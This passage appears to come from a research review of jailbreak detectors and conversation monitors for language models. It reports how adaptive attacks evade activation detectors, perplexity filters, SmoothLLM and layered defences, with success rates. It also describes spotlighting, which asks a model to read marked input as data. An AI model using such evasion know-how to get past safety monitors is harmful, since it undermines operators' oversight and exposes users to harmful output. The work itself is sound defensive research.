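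The sixth defence in the audit was a monitor that reads the conversation so far after every turn. It gives each turn a harmfulness score and adds up the scores with CUSUM. Pratap and colleagues tested it on 1,000 four-turn attacks per model.

| Model | Single-message attacks that succeeded, no defence | Four-turn attacks that succeeded | Four-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 75.7% | 12.7% |
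| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 56.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 34.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 5.0% | 0.6% |

DeepSeek refused all the single-message attacks but complied with three-quarters of the longer ones. A developer who tested only single messages would have considered it one of the safest of the six models.

The monitor flagged 306 of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks (12.11%). It also flagged 523 of the other 3,474 conversations (15.1%), which the audit reports as a false positive rate. But those conversations appear to be failed attacks, which a monitor should flag, so the 15.1% doesn't show how often it would interrupt ordinary users. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that datasets differ on whether they count every attempt as a jailbreak or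 only the successful ones.

Flagging only 14% of all attacks is a very poor result. Part of the reason may be that a keyword search scored the turns in half of the conversations, while a language model scored the other half. The audit doesn't report the two halves separately, but even if the language model made all 306 detections, it would have caught only about 24% of the jailbreaks in its half, assuming an even split.

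### Monitors that read the conversation

The developers of this kind of monitor had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, DecomposedHarm, which splits harmful tasks into innocent-looking steps. The audit used its own scoring rule and different attacks, so it doesn't refute that figure.

In a later study, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) got results much closer to the developers' figure. They turned 582 harmful and 583 harmless task sequences from DecomposedHarm into transcripts of an AI agent at work. A language model then read each transcript step by step and rated how suspicious it was from 1 to 10.

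At a false positive rate of at most 10%, a Gemma 4 monitor caught 78% of the harmful transcripts when given only the agent's current message and 96% when given the whole conversation. However, if 1 conversation in 1,000 were an attack, a monitor that flagged 10% of harmless conversations would raise about 100 false alarms for each attack it caught.

Pramod and colleagues also measured how often alarms were well timed, meaning that they came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. The monitor that caught 96% raised a well-timed alarm only 17% of the time, and the best monitor did so about half the time. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps.

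Flagging a real attack early isn't much of a problem for a chatbot, but it may mean that the monitor is reacting to alarming topics. In a related test, the agent refused as soon as it reached the first harmful step, yet monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts with most models.

These transcripts were probably easier to judge than the audit's role-play conversations, because an agent's tool calls show what it is doing, while the purpose of a story can stay hidden until the final answer. One model also wrote all the agent's messages and simulated every tool, and no attacker tried to fool the monitor.

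### False alarms on real conversations

Real users' conversations are a harder test. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) adapts GradSafe, a detector that compares the gradient a prompt produces in the model with the gradient from known unsafe prompts. The adapted version scores groups of consecutive user messages and keeps the highest score in each conversation.

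On Llama 3.1, the detector separated 537 human-written attacks from 183 synthetic harmless conversations with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC fell to 0.76 against 2,000 real chatbot conversations of similar length to the attacks. A threshold chosen on the synthetic conversations flagged over 90% of the real ones, which would make the detector useless.

This detector did best on single messages and got worse with more context, because harmless messages in the same group diluted the signal. Pramod and colleagues found the opposite with language models as monitors, presumably because a language model can relate the messages to one another.

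Checking messages one at a time didn't help detect Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates. On 149 successful attacks, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. Sheta and colleagues explain that the user's messages stay close to ordinary ones right up to the harmful reply. Their detector reads only the user's messages, so it misses whatever the model's replies contribute.

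### A guarantee for conversations

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a conversation monitor that is guaranteed, under certain conditions, to catch a chosen share of attacks. The monitor gives each conversation a safety score, updates it every turn and ends the conversation if the score falls to a threshold, which is set using a sample of known attacks.

Suppose an operator has 99 sample attacks and wants to stop 95% of new ones before the user sees anything harmful. The operator picks the least strict threshold that stops at least 95 of the 99 in time. In general, with n samples and a target share γ, the threshold must stop at least (n + 1)γ of them. A 95% target therefore needs at least 19 samples.

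This guarantee, unlike SmoothLLM's, doesn't depend on the attack having a fragile suffix. It assumes that new attacks are exchangeable with the samples, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of attackers and methods. If people invent a new kind of jailbreak, the 95% guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how many harmless conversations the system interrupts. A system that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it. The number of harmless conversations the threshold interrupts depends on how well the score separates them from attacks, so a weak detector with this guarantee could be unusable.

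### Do gibberish suffixes still work?

If newer models ignored adversarial suffixes, detectors built for them would matter much less. The evidence from 2026 is mixed.

*SALSA* (2026), which samples suffixes from a learned distribution, reports a 100% success rate on three newer open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-Small-24B. Newer safety training alone doesn't stop adversarial suffixes.

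In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that gibberish attacks generated by GCG worked less well against AI agents than readable attacks written by TAP. They tested prompt injections rather than jailbreaks.

GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's unstable search at a reasonable computing budget. Attacks they optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. TAP, which could query GPT-5 directly, succeeded about 5% of the time, and at least one of its four attempts worked in 30% of the test cases.

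An attacker can download a small open model's weights and use them to search for suffixes, so a filter for GCG-style suffixes is still worth running on such a model. For a closed commercial model, readable attacks seem to be the bigger threat.

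## Attackers who know the detector

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, so they describe how a detector performs when it first goes into service. Once attackers notice that their prompts have stopped working, they will change them, and if they know how the detector works, they can look for its weak points. A defence therefore needs to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed using knowledge of the defence.

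A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. A failure shows that someone can beat the defence, but a defence may pass only because the tester's attack was weak.

### Ten broken image detectors

Researchers who work on image classifiers learned this in 2017. An attacker can make tiny changes to a picture that cause a classifier to mislabel it. Nobody could build a classifier that reliably resisted such changes, so several groups tried to detect the altered pictures instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

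- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than believed even against the zero-knowledge attacker. The perfect-knowledge attacker beat all ten. Five gave no protection, three made attacks slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

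One detector caught 98.5% of attacks on images of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. When the attacker knew everything about the detector, every attack succeeded, with changes to the image only about 10% larger.

Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious informed attack often made a defence look much stronger than it was.

### Tramèr's theorem

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a theoretical reason to distrust such detectors. A detector here can either label a picture or reject it. It is robust on a picture x within distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every picture within ε of x. Tramèr proved that any detector robust in this sense can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and correctly labels every picture within ε/2 of x.

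The classifier runs the detector on the picture it receives, x̂, and returns the detector's label if it gives one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label.

To prove that this works, suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂.

1. If the detector labels x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.
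2. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.
3. Any picture x′ that the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, which is at most ε/2 from x. So x′ is within ε of x.
4. The detector accepted x′ and is robust within ε, so its label for x′ is correct.

The search could take impossibly long, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. But nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust just by spending more computation on each picture, so even a slow classifier of this kind would be a breakthrough.

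Tramèr used this to check the claims of 14 published detectors. Twelve implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. For example, one detector's results implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best known classifier reached 30%. It is more likely that the tests were too easy, since most of them used only fixed attacks.

### Does the theorem apply to prompts?

Step 3 of the proof requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The minimum number of single-token edits needed to turn one text into another satisfies it, so the theorem formally applies to prompts too.

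It has little bearing on jailbreaks, though, because it assumes that everything within ε of the original has the same correct label. A tiny change to a picture of a cat leaves a picture of a cat, but changing one word can make a harmful request harmless. Attackers also have no reason to keep their changes small, since, as Jain and colleagues point out, people don't inspect prompts before the model reads them. A prompt can be as long as the model accepts, and a PAIR jailbreak may share hardly any wording with the plain request.

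A simpler argument leads to a similar conclusion for harmful requests. Tramèr's proof needs a search because a detector can reject a picture of a cat without recognising the cat. But refusing is the correct response to a harmful request, so a system that catches every disguised harmful request and lets harmless ones through has classified them all correctly. Building it is as hard as building a model that can't be jailbroken. Detection is easier only if the detector targets one kind of disguise, such as gibberish suffixes, and an attacker who knows that can use another kind.

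### Encouraging results in 2023

The first informed attacks on prompt detectors did surprisingly badly. Jain and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of their perplexity filters. Nearly all the resulting prompts could get past the whole-prompt filter. Only about 20% got past the windowed filter, and at that point the suffixes were about as effective as no suffix.

The best variant tested did somewhat better: its suffixes worked 52% of the time and got past the windowed filter 32% of the time. If those two outcomes were independent, about 17% of attacks would achieve both. Requests with no suffix succeeded 5% of the time on Vicuna and 31% on Guanaco, so the attacker probably gained very little.

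Jain and colleagues showed with one example that an attacker with full access to a defense's paraphrasing model could get an attack string through it intact. They expected this to be much harder if the operator kept the model secret.

The SmoothLLM paper also reports an attack on its own defence. GCG needs gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output, and SmoothLLM's random edits and vote don't provide any. The attack therefore optimised suffixes against a simplified stand-in that does, then used them on the real defence with ten copies of each prompt. These suffixes were no stronger than ones made for an undefended model.

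Both groups' explanations are based on the difficulty of optimising text. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only replace a token or leave it as it is, which makes the search slow and clumsy. Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier, and they warned that better search methods might appear.

The SmoothLLM result is the weaker of the two because it shows only that one attack on a stand-in failed, and an attacker who uses readable prompts doesn't need gradients. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reported that stronger informed attacks defeated most of the published defences it tested.

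### Re-testing the activation detectors

Detectors that use a model's activations have fared especially badly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested their own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), and four older ones against an attacker with full access to the model and the detector. They set each detector to flag about 5% of harmless prompts. These are the results on Llama-2.

| Detector | Ordinary GCG attacks caught | Informed attacks caught | Informed attacks that worked and escaped |
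|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% |

On Vicuna, the four older detectors caught none of the informed attacks, and MTK caught 85%.

The last column is the attack's success rate multiplied by the share of attacks that escaped detection. This assumes that escaped attacks work as often as the others. If every escaped attack worked, MTK's figure would be 24% instead of 17%.

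MTK clearly did best, but it faced a weaker kind of attack. The attacker could optimise directly against the older detectors' scores. MTK ranks a prompt's neighbours, and ranks don't change smoothly, so the attacker had to optimise against approximations instead. Part of MTK's advantage may disappear when someone finds a better approximation.

The sample may also be small. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried 27 versions of the attack on Llama-2, and the most successful one both worked and escaped detection 19% of the time. Most of the detection rates they report for these versions are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that each rate comes from about 21 attacks. If so, a detection rate of 76% could easily be 60% or 90% in a larger test.

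JBShield shows why developers' tests of their own defences need outside confirmation. Its developers reported that no attacks succeeded on Llama-3-8B, even ones aimed at the signals it measures. Derya and Sunar then attacked it knowing how it worked. In their most successful main test, they produced suffixes for 88 of 100 harmful requests, and 47 of those 88 suffixes (53.4%) got past the detector and obtained a harmful answer.

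Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples left the attack's success rate between 43.6% and 64.1%, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't fully explain the weakness. JBShield has a second stage that adjusts the model's activations after an alarm. With that stage running, the attack still succeeded up to 30.7% of the time in the main tests.

Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV, their own replacement, with full knowledge of its calibration data and threshold. The better of two attacks succeeded on 7 of 100 requests. About 95% of the suffixes could jailbreak the model, but RTV flagged almost all of those as unusual.

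The 7% figure is a good result, but it comes from the detector's own developers, as JBShield's 0% did, and it covers only suffix attacks on one model. RTV missed 42% of ordinary PAIR prompts, which were created without knowledge of the detector, so 7% is not a limit on what an informed attacker could achieve. Derya and Sunar note that other researchers have beaten related detectors by altering a model's embeddings directly, and they leave open whether RTV would withstand such an attack.

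### Running PAIR against the defended model

Lin and colleagues, who developed Disrupt-and-Rectify, ran PAIR directly against several defended models. PAIR revises its prompts based on the model's replies, so it can adjust to a defence without information about how the defence works. Each cell gives the success rate of prompts made for the undefended model, then the rate when PAIR attacked the defended one.

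| Defence | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 96% → 98% | 32% → 32% | 42% → 46% |
| Erase-and-check | 6% → 12% | 6% → 6% | 8% → 10% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% → 60% | 24% → 28% | 34% → 40% |
| SemanticSmooth | 22% → 28% | 14% → 16% | 24% → 22% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 20% → 22% | 10% → 12% | 12% → 16% |

All of these percentages are even, which suggests that there were 50 requests and that a two-point difference is one attack. The rises are therefore small and could mostly be due to chance, though nearly all the changes are in the same direction.

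Lin and colleagues' tests don't show that Disrupt-and-Rectify can withstand informed attackers. They didn't adapt GCG, because the defence, like SmoothLLM, provides no gradients. As far as their account shows, they also didn't give PAIR a description of the defence.

### A layered defence

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, combined existing defences that act before and after the model replies:

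1. The software puts markers around the user's message, and the system prompt asks the model to read the marked text as data rather than as commands. This is called spotlighting.
2. It adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations after the message, known as a self-reminder.
3. The model writes a reply.
4. The same model reads only that reply, in a fresh context, and judges whether it is harmful. If so, the user gets a refusal instead.

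The tests used 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The attacker was another language model that wrote readable prompts and had up to ten tries per request. It saw the defended model's replies but was not told which defence was in use. These are the attack success rates.

| Defence | Qwen2.5, fixed prompt | Qwen2.5, ten tries | Llama-3.1, fixed prompt | Llama-3.1, ten tries |
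|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Attacks succeeded least often against the layered defence in every column, but an attacker with ten tries still beat it on nearly half of the requests to Qwen. On Llama, its advantage over the self-reminder alone was not statistically significant.

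Testing with fixed prompts can also mislead an operator about which defence to choose. On Llama, spotlighting and the self-reminder looked equally good against fixed prompts, but an attacker with ten tries beat spotlighting about twice as often as it beat the self-reminder.

The rises are much larger than in Lin and colleagues' test, probably because that test started from prompts that PAIR had already revised against an undefended model, whereas Bayoumi and colleagues started from a single try with a fixed prompt. Most of the rise seems to come from the extra tries. At 9.7% per try, ten unrelated tries would succeed at least once 64% of the time, so an attacker could reach 45% without learning anything from earlier tries.

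Some of the rise may also come from judging errors, because the attack stops as soon as the judge marks a reply as harmful. A judge that wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as harmful would have an 18% chance of producing at least one false success in ten tries.

The protection also made the models refuse more harmless prompts that sound alarming. On XSTest's set of these, the refusal rate rose from 9.6% to 19.6% for Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% for Llama. Ordinary users' prompts should cause fewer refusals.

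Bayoumi and colleagues first used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection. The classifier labeled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. They dropped the classifier and now protect every prompt.

### Secrecy and randomness

Jain and colleagues give Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID as examples of commercial systems that already depend on secrecy. Secrecy can matter a lot for a prompt detector too. HiddenDetect caught 83% of attacks from people who weren't aiming at it, but only 4% from those who knew everything about it. Real attackers may fall between these extremes, knowing the general method from a published paper but not the operator's exact settings. Carlini and Wagner found that attackers with this limited knowledge could still beat image detectors by practising on a copy they had trained themselves.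 None of the 2026 tests described here measured how well such an attacker would do against a prompt detector.

Hiding the replies to failed attempts from the attacker seems to help little. Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their attack on 100 requests to Qwen, telling the attacker only that each try had failed. The attacker beat the layered defence on 41 requests, compared with 48 when it could read the replies, a difference that was not statistically significant.

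Secrecy may do more to stop attackers from reusing prompts. Bayoumi and colleagues took the prompts that beat a defended Qwen and tried each one once on Llama with the same defence, and only 7% worked.

Random edits make a defence hard to optimise against, but there is little evidence that randomness itself adds protection. The SmoothLLM paper doesn't compare random edits with fixed ones against an informed attacker. Tramèr notes that randomised defences are notoriously hard to evaluate, so a failed attack on one is weak evidence that it is secure. Randomness can also help an attacker who tries repeatedly. If a defence stops a given prompt 95% of the time at random, an attacker who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

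### Raising the attacker's costs

A defence can be useful even if attackers can beat it, as long as beating it takes enough effort. RTV is the best example. The attack on RTV took an average of 514.5 search steps per request, 13 times the 39.6 steps for the attack on JBShield. It also succeeded far less often, so each success took roughly 90 times as many steps.

These compute requirements apply to GCG-style searches. Bayoumi and colleagues' attack generated readable prompts and took about four minutes per request on one consumer graphics card. Making suffix searches require more compute won't deter someone who can use that method instead.

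An operator could also watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger a detector. Jain and colleagues suggest using perplexity filters this way, as part of a wider effort to find malicious users, but they didn't test it. Suppose a detector flags 30% of attack attempts and 1% of harmless prompts, with independent errors. Someone who makes ten attempts has a 97% chance of triggering at least one alarm. A harmless user who sends 100 prompts has a 63% chance, so the operator would have to look at how often each account triggers alarms. Monitoring accounts wouldn't help against attackers who develop a suffix on their own copy of an open model and send it once.

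### Combining signals

If two detectors each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, flagging a prompt when either one detects an attack misses only 4%. But an attacker who knows both detectors can target them at once, so their misses may not be independent. Combining the detectors this way also produces more false alarms than using either one alone.

How a detector combines its signals also matters. JBShield flags a prompt only if two signals both cross their thresholds. In Derya and Sunar's tests, one signal crossed its threshold on every attack, but the other almost never did, so the attacks got through. Using more measurements doesn't guarantee safety either. Derya and Sunar point out that researchers have beaten detectors that use thousands of activation values, far more than RTV's 15 numbers.

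Bayoumi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on combining different defences. Against fixed prompts on Qwen, spotlighting alone allowed 20.3% of attacks to succeed. Adding the self-reminder reduced this to 18.3%, and checking the reply as well reduced it to 9.7%. On Llama, the reply check reduced the rate from 6.0% to 4.0%. The reply check caused only 16 of the 49 wrongful refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama, so most came from the changes to the prompt.

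They explain that the two prompt-based defences share a weakness because both depend on the model obeying an added instruction. As evidence, they report that the attacker also beat the self-reminder on 73% of the requests where it beat spotlighting on Qwen. That is only about 13 percentage points higher than would be expected if the two defences failed independently, since the attacker beat the self-reminder on 60% of all requests.

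The reply check is probably valuable because it examines something different, namely what the model wrote. But it depends on the model recognising its own harmful output, and the attacker can try to get the answer in a form that the model doesn't recognise. Bayoumi and colleagues measured the check's separate contribution only against fixed prompts, so its contribution against an attacker who gets ten tries is unknown.
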